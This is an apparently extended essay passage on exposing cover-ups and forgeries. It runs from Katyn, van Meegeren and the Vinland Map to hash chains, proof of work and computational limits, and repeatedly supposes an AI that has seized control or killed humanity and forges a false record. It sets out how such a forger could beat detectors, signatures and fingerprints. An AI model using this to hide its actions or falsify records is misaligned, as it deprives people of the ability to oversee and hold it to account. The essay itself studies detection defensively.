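Even a successful clean-up can be incriminating. At the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the defence's forensic expert argued that some of the dead had been killed in combat. The judges could not rule this out for every body. But the graves contained at least 448 blindfolds and 423 wires or cords for tying hands, and of the 1,843 bodies whose sex the experts could determine, all but one were male. The judges also concluded that nobody would have needed to take such extreme measures as digging up and hiding the bodies if most had been soldiers killed in battle, so they counted the reburials as evidence of mass execution.

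Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has cleared a site to hide something, and that half of such clear-ups leave the site looking perfectly clean. If the examiner then finds the site perfectly clean, how much that should change the 10 per cent estimate depends on how often innocent sites look the same.

| Share of innocent sites that look just as clean | Chance that this site is a cover-up |
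|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% |

In the first row, the clean site is very strong evidence of a cover-up. In the last row, it counts slightly in the actor's favour, because a cover-up would have been more likely than an innocent history to leave traces. A newly bombed building belongs near the top of the table, since ruins do not normally vanish within weeks. A patch of ground after ten million years belongs at the bottom, because natural processes would have removed most traces anyway.

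The examiner also has to know what an undisturbed site looks like. Human investigators can compare one Bosnian field with another, but a visitor who had never seen another planet like Earth might not realise that a smooth layer of sediment was strange. The visitor could compare different parts of the planet, but would find no untouched ground if the actor had treated them all alike.

Finding nothing can also mean that nobody has looked properly. If a search would find remains nine times out of ten when they are there, finding none cuts the odds that they are there to a tenth of what they were. If it would find them only one time in ten, finding none cuts the odds by only a tenth. The investigators who spent a few days at Treblinka carried out something like the weaker kind of search, and they still found remains. Both the people who thought the Nazis had destroyed everything and the deniers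 who said there had been nothing to destroy treated that search as the stronger kind.

Investigators can strongly suspect a cover-up without knowing what the actor was hiding. Syria might have cleared Dair Alzour to protect a secret missile factory, though the uranium particles made that explanation less likely. An AI might likewise remove all traces of its early years to keep a rival from learning how it works. An examiner who punished every gap in the record would punish that AI along with murderers, but excusing gaps would encourage murderers to destroy evidence. Some actors also put false evidence in place of what they removed, as the Nazis tried to do with the farmhouse at Treblinka and the Soviet Union did with fabricated evidence about its massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn.

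## How forged evidence is found out

Any part of a forgery that an examiner can inspect may contain a mistake. A genuine object carries marks of every process it has been through. A seventeenth-century painting, for example, contains canvas and oil from plants that grew in that century's air, and lead smelted at the time. A forger has to match the effects of all these processes, including effects that nobody has yet thought to measure.

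A false account of a mass killing must match far more evidence, because thousands of deaths affect families, letters and official files far from the graves. The Soviet Union faced this problem with its false account of the Katyn massacre.

### The false account of Katyn

In September 1939 the Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland and took thousands of Polish officers, police and officials prisoner. Fischer writes in *Stalin's Killing Field* that Stalin signed an order to shoot them on 5 March 1940, and that the NKVD, his secret police, killed 21,857 people that spring. The NKVD buried more than 4,000 of them in Katyn Forest, near Smolensk. German troops captured the area in the summer of 1941, and in April 1943 Germany announced that it had found the graves. The Soviet government replied that the Germans had shot the prisoners.

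The dispute was over whether the Soviet Union had killed the prisoners in the spring of 1940 or Germany had killed them in the autumn of 1941, so the date of death would show who was responsible.

Soviet forces recaptured Smolensk in September 1943, and the NKVD removed evidence from the site. In January 1944 a Soviet commission under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko exhumed 925 bodies. The Soviet Special Commission's *The Truth About Katyn* claims that the Germans captured the Poles, who had been building roads while held in three labour camps west of Smolensk, and shot them in the autumn of 1941. Three women who had worked at a nearby country house testified that they had heard regular single shots and seen blood on German uniforms.

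The commission also listed nine documents from the bodies, all dated too late for the Soviet Union to be guilty. They included a paper icon dated 4 April 1941, receipts from one of the labour camps, and an unposted card dated 20 June 1941, two days before Germany invaded. All nine came from just six bodies, and five of the documents came from two of those.

The Soviet account had an obvious weakness, because the Germans had exhumed thousands of bodies and reported no papers from after the spring of 1940. The commission said that the Germans had made about 500 Russian prisoners remove the later papers, missed a few, and then shot the prisoners. The torn pockets on the bodies fitted this claim. With this explanation, the lack of later papers no longer counted against the Soviet account, but there was a new gap because the commission did not claim to have found the graves of the 500.

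### What the forgers could not reach

The US House Select Committee on the Katyn Forest Massacre (1952) heard 81 witnesses and unanimously concluded that the NKVD was guilty. Some of the best evidence lay where nobody could alter it by planting papers on the bodies.

Families in Poland stopped hearing from the prisoners in April and May 1940. The two directors of a Polish tracing bureau told the House committee that they had examined hundreds, virtually thousands, of letters from relatives, and that every one gave those months. Josef Mackiewicz, who visited the graves for the Polish underground in 1943, pointed out that a false German story would have been risky, because if the 11,000 prisoners had kept writing home until 1941, between 20,000 and 30,000 relatives could have exposed it.

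The bodies wore winter clothes, although temperatures around Smolensk in August and September 1941 were between 18 and 24 °C. The commission's own medical experts recorded greatcoats and scarves. They dated the shootings to between September and December, but none of the Soviet witnesses dated them later than September. The journalist Henry Cassidy testified that foreign correspondents had pointed out this mismatch during their visit. The Soviet authorities then held back the report for a couple of days, and Cassidy supposed they were rewriting it.

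In May 1943 the Germans took two captured American officers, John Van Vliet and Donald Stewart, to Katyn. Both expected a propaganda show, but each saw that the dead men's boots and uniforms were hardly worn. They knew from their own captivity that clothes would not have stayed in that condition through another year in a camp, let alone a year of building roads. A forger who had never been a prisoner might easily have missed this.

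Other details pointed to 1940. Major Adam Solski's diary ended on 9 April 1940, shortly after guards had driven him into a wood and taken his wedding ring. A former prisoner noticed from the Germans' published lists that the bodies had been dug up in the same groups in which the men had left their camp that spring. These groups were unlikely to have stayed together through more than a year in other camps.

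The commission also got the number of bodies wrong. It reported 11,000, but the Polish Red Cross had exhumed 4,143 and found only about 110 more. The Germans had also claimed 11,000, and two honest counts seldom arrive at the same wrong number, so the commission may have copied the German figure. But it also had another reason to choose a high number, which would help account for prisoners who had disappeared from other camps.

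The killers had used German ammunition. The manufacturer told the committee that his company had exported this type to eastern Europe before the war. The cartridges were genuine evidence, but an examiner who looked only at them would probably have wrongly blamed Germany.

Investigators also had to ask whether the Germans had planted the older documents, since Nazi propagandists hoped the discovery would divide the Allies. A small incident suggests they had not. The German officer who received visitors at the graves asked a Polish delegation why the name Kozelsk appeared on so many of the dead men's cards. Kozelsk was the camp where the Soviets had held them, which anyone who had forged the cards would have known. But the officer could have been pretending, or might not have been told about a forgery.

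The committee had political motives and accepted some poor evidence. It believed that the Soviets had drowned the prisoners from another camp, Ostashkov, in the White Sea, but the prisoners' graves were later found at Mednoye, hundreds of kilometres away. But Soviet archives eventually proved the committee right on the main question.

### Why the lie lasted 46 years

In 1981 the CIA analyst Robert Poirier published a study of photographs that German aircraft had taken of the Smolensk area on 17 flights between 1941 and 1944. As Fischer explains, they showed that the ground over the graves had changed before the Germans arrived and stayed the same throughout the occupation. They also showed the NKVD bulldozing graves after its return. The photographs already existed when the Soviet commission wrote its report, but the Germans held them.

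By then few independent historians needed convincing, but the Soviet government still stood by its story. It had submitted the commission's report to the Nuremberg war crimes trials as exhibit USSR-54, according to the introduction to the Soviet Special Commission (1944) report. The tribunal made no finding about who was guilty. According to Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN, 2020), the Soviet authorities first admitted on 13 April 1990 that the NKVD had killed the officers, more than 46 years after the false account became official.

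Russia released the execution order in 1992. It could easily have been lost, because in 1959 the head of the KGB had recommended that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, destroy the records of the killings. Khrushchev refused for reasons that remain unknown.

The forgery lasted so long mainly because powerful people didn't want to expose it. Van Vliet told the US Army in 1945 that the Soviets were guilty, but a general classified his report as top secret and the only copy disappeared. President Roosevelt suppressed another report with the same conclusion. The United States wanted Soviet help against Germany and then Japan. Poland's post-war government also censored the subject. If an AI had killed humans, an examiner who hoped to trade with it might also choose not to expose its forgery.

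### Dating the lead in a painting

Art forgers usually face buyers and museums that can have any object tested again. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren sold a fake Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring during the Second World War. When the Dutch authorities investigated him for selling a national treasure to the enemy, he confessed to painting it himself.

Van Meegeren prepared for the tests he knew about. *The Mysterious Box* (Keisch, 1970) describes how he scraped the paint off cheap old pictures to get old canvas, and chose pigments he thought Vermeer would have used. Oil paint takes many years to harden fully, so he added a chemical that turned into Bakelite, an early plastic, when he baked the picture. Experts working for the court found the Bakelite, and also found a modern blue pigment in some of the paintings. A few people still believed at least one of his pictures was a real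 Vermeer.

A test of white lead, a pigment artists have used for more than 2,000 years, later settled the matter. The pigment is made from ore that contains traces of uranium, which decays into radium-226 and eventually into lead-210. In undisturbed ore, the radium and the lead-210 have equal radioactivity. Smelting removes most of the radium but leaves the lead-210 in the metal. Because little radium is left to replenish the lead-210, its excess radioactivity halves every 22 years until it matches the radium's. Recent paint therefore has more radioactivity from lead-210 than from radium, while the two levels are equal in old paint.

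If *L* is the radioactivity of the lead-210 today and *R* that of the radium, the lead-210 in paint that is *t* years old must originally have had a radioactivity of

*L*₀ = *R* + (*L* − *R*) × 2^(*t*/22).

Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) illustrate the method with an imaginary painting. For each gram of lead, its paint gives 2.0 decays a minute from lead-210 and 0.1 from radium. If the paint were 300 years old, it would have started at

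0.1 + 1.9 × 2^(300/22) ≈ 24,000 decays a minute.

The most radioactive samples the team tested started at about 200, so the painting can't be that old. If it were 44 years old when tested, it would have started at about 8, which is quite ordinary.

The method can't give an exact date, because lead from different mines starts with very different amounts of lead-210. But Keisch and colleagues found a clear excess of lead-210 in nearly all their twentieth-century samples of artists' white lead. In ten samples from the eighteenth century or earlier, they found no excess beyond the margin of error. Keisch reports that when scientists used the test on pictures believed to be van Meegeren's, none of the paint was more than 30 or 40 years old.

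Van Meegeren could have passed this test if he had known about it. Keisch and colleagues also measured a sixteenth-century English pipe and a piece of Roman lead, and both had lost nearly all their excess lead-210. A forger could make white lead from an old pipe, and the radioactivity would suggest that the paint was old.

However, white lead also contains carbon, which it absorbs during manufacture. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment* describes how researchers dated medieval white lead by this carbon. The test would expose a forger who had used lead from an old pipe but modern carbon dioxide. To pass both tests, a forger would need old carbon as well as old lead.

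### Carbon from nuclear tests

Living plants take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, from the air. After they die, half of what remains decays every 5,730 years. This is too slow to help much with recent art, because only 1.8 per cent decays in 150 years, and natural changes in the air's carbon-14 level can hide a difference that small.

Nuclear weapons tests made dating easier. Neutrons from the explosions turned nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, and by the mid-1960s the amount in the northern hemisphere's air had nearly doubled. Linseed oil from plants grown in those years contains far more carbon-14 than any oil a nineteenth-century painter could have used.

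Hendriks and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating*, tested this on a village scene signed "Sarah Honn" and dated 1866. Chemistry World's *Dawn of the atomic age helps carbon dating detect forged art* identifies it as a known fake by the American forger Robert Trotter. The team took one canvas fibre and a paint chip weighing less than 200 micrograms, about a hundredth of the sample the lead test needed.

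Trotter, like van Meegeren, had put new paint on an old canvas. The oil in the paint came from plants that had grown after 1950. The fibre alone would not have exposed him. According to Lopatka, in *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art*, it could have come from any time between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, because carbon-14 levels varied so much before 1950.

Varnish and later repairs can spoil this test by adding carbon of a different age. Burning fossil fuels is also making the test less useful for new forgeries. It releases carbon dioxide that contains no carbon-14, and by the early 2020s this had diluted the carbon-14 in the air to roughly its level before the nuclear tests. A forger who buys fresh linseed oil today may therefore pass the test that caught Trotter.

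### Titanium in the Vinland Map

In 1965 Yale University unveiled a map that seemed to date from about 1440 and to show part of North America, half a century before Columbus sailed. The parchment was probably medieval, and Artnet News reports that experts now think it came from the blank end sheets of a genuine manuscript. So dating the parchment could not reveal the forgery, just as dating the canvas could not expose Trotter.

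The ink on the Vinland Map is modern. In the 1970s, scientists found a titanium compound in small samples of it. NHPR's *The Vinland Map, Thought To Be The Oldest Map Of America* (2021) reports that nobody used this compound in ink until the 1920s, nearly 500 years after the map's supposed date. Supporters of the map objected that the samples were too few and might have been contaminated. In 2021, a team at Yale scanned the whole map with X-rays, which make each chemical element emit X-rays at characteristic energies. The scan found titanium throughout the ink, which stray contamination is unlikely to explain.

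The team also found that someone had altered a Latin note on the back with modern ink, so that it looked like a medieval bookbinder's instruction for placing the map in a larger volume. The forger may have done this to make the map more convincing, but it left more modern ink for examiners to detect.

Even so, the map took a long time to discredit. According to Yale Daily News' *Yale releases new study proving — again — that the so-called oldest map*, the British Museum first rejected it 64 years before the 2021 study. A forger who only needed people to believe the map for a few decades would have succeeded.

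### How many tests are enough

These cases suggest that many weak tests can be more useful than one strong one. Suppose that an examiner has *k* tests, and that each has a probability *q* of exposing a fake, whatever the others find. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If each test catches only one fake in five (*q* = 0.2), then 20 tests together catch 98.8 per cent.

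But the tests must be independent, and the forger must not have prepared for them. The next table gives the chance of catching a fake with 20 such tests when these conditions fail.

| What the forger has done | Chance that at least one test exposes the fake |
|---|---|
| Prepared for none of the tests | 98.8% |
| Learned how to beat 10 of them | 89% |
| Learned how to beat 15 of them | 67% |
| Learned how to beat 19 of them | 20% |
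| Made one choice that has an even chance of beating all 20 | 49% |
| Learned how to beat all 20 | 0% |

The fifth row shows why forgers like genuine old materials. The maker of the Vinland Map drew it on medieval parchment, so the parchment would pass any test of its age. More tests of the parchment would have revealed nothing new about the map. Tests of the ink were useful because the forger had obtained the ink separately.

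Keisch and colleagues remark that forgeries tend to improve as forgers learn about new detection methods and find ways around them. Examiners could counter this by keeping some tests secret or choosing tests at random, but people have less reason to trust a verdict if nobody will explain how the examiner reached it.

Running many tests also raises the risk of rejecting genuine objects. If each test wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, 20 independent tests will raise at least one false alarm for

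1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

of genuine objects. If the examiner rejects an object only when it fails at least two tests, the share of genuine objects rejected falls to 1.7 per cent, while the examiner still catches 93 per cent of fakes. This is why it mattered that the boots, letters and winter clothes at Katyn all pointed to the same date. Each could have had an innocent explanation, but it would have been a strange coincidence for all of them to mislead in the same way.

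### Pictures and voices made by AI

Computer files offer far fewer physical clues. A digital photograph has no canvas or ink that an examiner could date, only a list of numbers that an AI can produce as easily as a camera can. An examiner can still check whether the numbers fit the way a real recording would have been made. Shadows should match the position of the lights, a voice should echo as it would in the room, and each camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of its own. But once a forger knows about one of these checks, they can train an AI to pass it.

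Most automatic detectors are AI models trained on real and generated files. They may learn the quirks of particular generators, such as a faint grid that appears when a program enlarges a small picture, and then fail on a generator that works differently. A fair evaluation of a detector therefore has to include files from generators absent from its training data, as well as compressed or cropped files, which are common online. People who judge pictures by eye have the same difficulty. Many learned to look for extra fingers, which stopped being useful when generators got better at drawing hands.

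A forger who can run a copy of the detector can keep making new versions until one passes. If the detector catches 95 per cent of versions and each attempt is independent, the forger needs only 20 attempts on average.

When fakes are rare, most of the files that even an accurate detector flags can be real. Suppose a detector classifies 95 per cent of both real and fake files correctly, and 1 per cent of files are fake. Among 10,000 files, it will correctly flag 95 fakes and wrongly flag 495 real files, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged files will be fake.

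With signed provenance, a camera can add a digital signature to each picture it takes, using a secret key stored only in the camera. Anyone can then check that a camera with that key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This works however realistic fakes become, because a forger needs the key as well as a convincing picture. Editing programs can add signed notes of any changes they make.

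A signature does not prove that the scene was real. Somebody could point a genuine camera at a screen, or at people who have been forced to smile. A forger could also extract the signing key from a camera or get help from the camera's maker. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, because most genuine pictures never had one and websites often remove signatures from uploaded files.

The receipts at Katyn had a similar flaw, because a receipt from a Soviet camp is good evidence only if the Soviet authorities were honest, and they were the suspects. An AI that controlled every camera and signing key on Earth could produce signed records of any false history. Signatures would help an outside examiner much more if someone beyond the AI's control had received copies of the records when they were signed.

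### A forger that can place atoms

A forger that could put every atom of an object where it wanted could give its paint the right balance of lead-210 and radium, match the proportion of carbon-14 to the painting's supposed age and leave out the titanium. Testing a single atom couldn't reveal whether it had been in the painting for 300 years or arrived yesterday, because all atoms of lead-210 are identical, as are all atoms of carbon-14. With a genuine painting to copy, the forger could also reproduce marks that it didn't understand, and even a test invented a century later might not distinguish the copy from the original.

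A false history is harder to make than a copy because the forger has no original to work from. An AI that had killed everyone and wanted to fake 1,000 years of happy human life would have to work out what that life would have done to bones, buildings, rubbish and lake mud. It could reproduce the effects of every process it knew about and still overlook one, as van Meegeren overlooked the decay of lead-210. The more physics and chemistry the AI knew, the fewer overlooked processes an examiner could find.

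The AI could avoid much of this difficulty by letting real processes produce the evidence. Van Meegeren used real old canvas, and the bodies at Katyn were real Polish officers in their own uniforms. An AI could likewise raise people on a false history, as described earlier, and their bones and rubbish would be genuine evidence from the years they lived through. It would have to forge evidence only from before then, so an examiner would do best to look for evidence from those earlier years.

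Tests invented later can help only if something survives to be tested. Examiners who suspect a forgery should therefore run the tests they have and also keep untouched samples. A forger in control of the object can destroy it before better tests exist.

Control over atoms also doesn't help a forger change evidence that is out of reach. The NKVD could put a postcard in a dead man's coat, but it could not put letters from 1941 into thousands of Polish homes or change photographs in German archives. For an AI that ruled the whole Earth, the nearest equivalent to such evidence would be light that had already left the planet.

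But that light would be little help in checking a claim about a single grave. The Soviet commission described the larger grave at Katyn as about 60 metres across. By the rough rule for telescopes given earlier, an examiner ten light-years away would need a telescope about 70 times as wide as the Earth to make it out.

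## What computation a convincing forgery requires

Light from a distant planet carries too little detail to show what happened at a single grave. A written record can hold that detail, but a forger can rewrite it. To make rewriting detectable, someone can compute a hash of the original record, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and send it where the forger can't reach it. The forger then needs a false record with the same hash, and finding one might take more computation than even a superintelligence could perform.

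### Linking records together

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses how to prove the date of a digital file when files are so easy to change. In one method, a time-stamping service calculates each fingerprint from the new file and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all the earlier files.

In a toy version with three documents, each document is a number. The service adds the previous fingerprint to that number, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint.

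| Document | Original chain | Chain after someone changes 417 to 418 |
|---|---|---|
| First: 417 | 417² = 173,889 → 889 | 418² = 174,724 → 724 |
| Second: 250 | (889 + 250)² = 1,297,321 → 321 | (724 + 250)² = 948,676 → 676 |
| Third: 836 | (321 + 836)² = 1,338,649 → 649 | (676 + 836)² = 2,286,144 → 144 |

If a newspaper has printed the last fingerprint, 649, anyone with a copy can see that the altered chain is wrong.

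The toy rule is a bad hash, though, because a forger who replaces 417 with 583 also gets 889, and the rest of the chain stays the same. Real hash functions make such substitutes very hard to find. The widely used SHA-256 mixes a file in 64 steps and produces 256 bits, so it has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible fingerprints.

Haber and Stornetta designed their procedures so that nobody could feasibly back-date a file, even with the time-stamping service's help. A dishonest service would have to change fingerprints it had already given to other people. The company Surety has run a chain of this kind since 1995 and publishes its fingerprints in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020).

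According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), to show that a document was written no earlier than a certain moment, its writer has to include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's share prices. To show that it was written no later than a certain moment, the writer has to cause an observable event that depends on the document, such as printing its fingerprint.

A timestamping service can also combine document fingerprints in a tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one is left. Printing that one fingerprint can cover a trillion documents, and proving that a particular document was among them takes only about 40 other fingerprints.

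### Making each link expensive

A printed fingerprint is useless if the actor can replace every copy of the newspaper. *Proof of work*, the method behind Bitcoin, makes rebuilding the chain require a lot of computation. Whoever adds a link must find a number that, when hashed with the link's contents, gives a fingerprint starting with a required number of zero bits. The best known method is trial and error. If the first 40 bits must be zero, finding such a number takes about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, tries on average, while checking it takes one hash.

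Changing an old link invalidates the number in that link and in every later one. A forger who alters a record 1,000 links back must therefore make about 10¹⁵ tries to find replacement numbers and overtake the honest users, who keep adding links.

An actor in sole control of a planet has no honest users to overtake and can build more efficient machines. Bitcoin's computers made roughly 10²¹ tries a second in 2025, or 3 × 10²⁸ in a year. At about 20 joules per trillion tries, that took 6 × 10¹⁷ joules. If each try erased only one bit, the same work would need at least 9 × 10⁷ joules under Landauer's limit, the least heat that erasing information must produce. That is 25 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric car uses in 150 kilometres. A real try erases thousands of bits, but even at 10,000 bits per try the minimum is only 250 megawatt-hours.

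Proof of work protects a record against rivals with similar machines, but it would hardly slow an actor whose computers were billions of times more efficient than those that built the chain.

### Trying every possibility

Matching a fingerprint that somebody else has published is far harder. If the forger can only guess, it needs about 2²⁵⁶ tries to find a false file that fits. At 300 K, with one erased bit per try, the minimum energy is

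2²⁵⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or about 10⁴⁴ joules over ten billion years. The forger would need the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns.

This limit is on resources, so the search remains possible in principle. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 2.7 K, the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills the sky, would need only about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, a quarter of what a galaxy of 100 billion Suns would radiate. Doubling the length of the fingerprint to 512 bits adds almost no work for honest users and makes the search infeasible again by a wide margin.

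A forger who plans ahead has a much easier task. Before publishing any fingerprint, it can write a true log and a false one, then make small changes to each, such as adding extra spaces, until a version of one has the same fingerprint as a version of the other. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of versions, so about 2¹²⁸ tries are enough. The forger publishes the shared fingerprint and later shows whichever log suits it.

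| Task | Number of tries | Minimum energy at 300 K, one bit erased per try |
|---|---|---|
| Redo a year of Bitcoin's proof of work | 3 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10⁷ joules |
| Find two files that share a 256-bit fingerprint | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁸ joules |
| Match a given 256-bit fingerprint | 10⁷⁷ | 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules |
| Match a given 512-bit fingerprint | 10¹⁵⁴ | 4 × 10¹³³ joules |

The 10¹⁸ joules in the second row are only about 1 per cent of the world's annual electricity use. A 256-bit fingerprint is therefore much better at stopping an actor from falsifying other people's records than at stopping it from falsifying its own.

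### Ways around the energy bound

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erases nothing avoids it. Bennett showed in 1973 that any calculation can run this way. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to return the rest of its memory to its starting state. In principle this removes the minimum energy requirement, but the forger still needs 10⁷⁷ tries. With 10³⁰ processors each making 10¹⁸ tries a second, that would take about 270 billion times the age of the universe.

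A quantum computer needs fewer steps because Lov Grover's search method, published in 1996, finds one item among *N* in roughly √*N* steps. It could match a 256-bit fingerprint in about 2¹²⁸ steps. In *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试*, the Chinese journalist 南 (2026) quotes an estimate by a technology officer at the security company Tenable that, at a trillion steps a second, the search would take about 800 million times the age of the universe. Adding machines speeds up the search only by the square root of their number, so finishing in 1,000 years would take about 10³² such computers.

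A better algorithm is the greater danger to the fingerprint, because all these figures apply only to a forger who searches blindly, and nobody has proved that a blind search is necessary.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI refuted one of the best-known assumptions about how hard such searches are. The assumption concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle made of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Solving it means deciding whether any choice of true and false values meets all the conditions. Matching a hash can be turned into this puzzle by treating every bit of the unknown file, and every bit produced during the calculation, as a variable.

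The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables always takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm beats this. Leaving aside smaller factors, its running time is 2 to the power of a constant times

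*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*).

The fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation on 16 October with no human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

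None of this breaks SHA-256. The result describes puzzles that grow without limit, whereas SHA-256 has a fixed size. The fraction also shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 1 for 100,000 variables and about a half for 10⁸⁰ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the algorithm's published settings that it tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

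Writing SHA-256 as a 3-SAT puzzle also makes the search look much larger than it is, because each intermediate bit becomes a variable, giving tens of thousands in total. An algorithm that cut the exponent from 50,000 to 5,000 would still need 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2²⁵⁶ of plain guessing. Fortnow similarly notes that the new algorithm gives no improvement on the travelling salesman problem, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

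A more general argument for trusting hashes is that many clever people have looked for shortcuts and found none. The refutation does weaken this argument, because the same was true of 3-SAT for 27 years.

### Attacks on real hash functions

Researchers test a hash function by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) describes an attack that can match any chosen fingerprint if SHA-256 stops after 19 of its 64 steps. The attack typically takes about 20 seconds on a single processor core, after 18 seconds of preparation. Attacking 20 steps takes about 191 hours on a ten-core computer.

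Theoretical attacks cover more steps but save very little computation. The best one that Wain lists covers 47 steps and takes about 2²⁵⁵·⁶ evaluations, only a quarter fewer than guessing. Wain says the new attacks don't threaten the full function. But for the older function SHA-1, researchers have found pairs of files that share a full fingerprint, which is what a forger who prepares two logs needs.

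AI systems have begun to find flaws of this kind. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that broke eight published cryptographic designs. One contained a hash that gave the same fingerprint to two different readable messages of equal length. In every case the fault lay in how the designers had combined the parts, not in the underlying mathematical assumption. A forger may likewise find it easier to attack the program that uses a good hash than the hash itself.

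Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July researchers used Claude to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. AES belongs to the same broad family of methods as SHA-256. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) considers it significant that the model got through only seven of the standard cipher's ten rounds and found no attack on the full version. This is fair evidence about one model in one month, but we can infer little from it about what a superintelligence could do.

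Signatures now look more vulnerable than hashes. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that tests of unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography the internet relies on, but they did not name the algorithms (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, 2026). Valsorda, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), infers from the US government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many systems use for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If so, a forger might sign a false record with somebody else's key, but still couldn't insert it into a previously published chain of hashes.

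Keepers of a record can also replace an ageing hash function before anyone breaks it. They use a stronger function to hash the record together with its old timestamp, then publish the new hash. This protects the record as long as someone repeats the process before each function is broken.

### Sending the fingerprint away

In *The Long Term Future of History*, Hanson proposes that distant listeners reflect a civilisation's history back to it, which would put the record out of reach of anyone at home. The listeners might alter the signal before returning it, so Hanson wants the sender to protect it with a hash that would show any change.

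The hash has to arrive by a route the listeners don't control, since somebody who can replace both the history and its hash can make the two match. The sender could keep the hash at home or spread it among many listeners. Hanson suggests a similar division for large archives, in which ships carry most of the data and light carries the hash that recipients use to check it. A 256-bit hash is 32 bytes, so even a very faint signal could deliver it.

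To get listeners' attention, Hanson proposes sending the message right after a gamma-ray burst, a brief and very bright flash from deep space, and aiming it directly away from the burst's source. The message then follows the burst, so listeners who have just seen the burst know when and where to look. They also have a modest reason to read the message, because it comes mixed with reflections of other civilisations' signals, perhaps including their own.

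If humans transmitted fingerprints of their archives today, anyone who received the signal could tell if an AI that took over later replaced those archives with invented ones. The AI could destroy the originals, but an examiner would know from the unmatched fingerprints that something was missing. The signal could not protect anything written after the takeover.

The weakness of this scheme is how long the hash must stay secure. If the listeners are a billion light years away, the sender waits at least two billion years for an answer, and Hanson says the hash must resist civilisations "eager to change history" throughout. SHA-1 became a US standard in 1995, and 22 years later researchers published the first two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Record keepers on Earth can renew a fingerprint, but the sender can't renew one that is already on its way. The sender could instead send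 several fingerprints of the same record made with very different functions, since a forger would then have to match all of them with one false file. But this helps only if at least one of the functions goes two billion years without anyone finding a shortcut.

### Histories that take time to make

Hashes are designed to make forgery require a lot of computation. Bennett has described a property, *logical depth*, that might make some histories computationally hard to fake even if nobody hashed them. The idea starts from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. The simplest explanation of a string of bits is the shortest program that prints it, and the string's depth is the time that program takes to run.

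A string of a million 1s is shallow, because a very short program prints it quickly. A string of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than a copy of the string, which prints quickly. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. Bennett's formal definition also allows programs slightly longer than the shortest, so that a string doesn't count as deep just because a slow program for it is a bit or two shorter than a fast one.

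Bennett illustrates depth with a row of cells that change colour according to a simple rule. The row starts with a regular pattern containing one small flaw, and an intricate wake spreads from the flaw. Only a large enough piece of the wake contains the evidence to infer its whole history.

In 1988 Bennett proved that a fast process has only a very small probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one, a result he calls the slow-growth law. It holds because short programs can be joined. If a short program makes *y* in a million steps, and a short routine turns *y* into *x* in another thousand, then together they form a short program that makes *x* in about 1,001,000 steps, so *x* can't be much deeper than that.

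A living planet seems to be deep, since its genomes and languages result from very long processes. The slow-growth law therefore suggests that nobody can quickly make a convincing false planet from nothing. But an AI that has killed humanity has real genomes, libraries and cities to start from. Copying a deep object is fast, so the AI only has to compute the false part.

The law also limits the number of steps and not the number of years. Suppose a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate. Eight billion people living for 1,000 years would then perform about

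8 × 10⁹ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10³⁵ operations.

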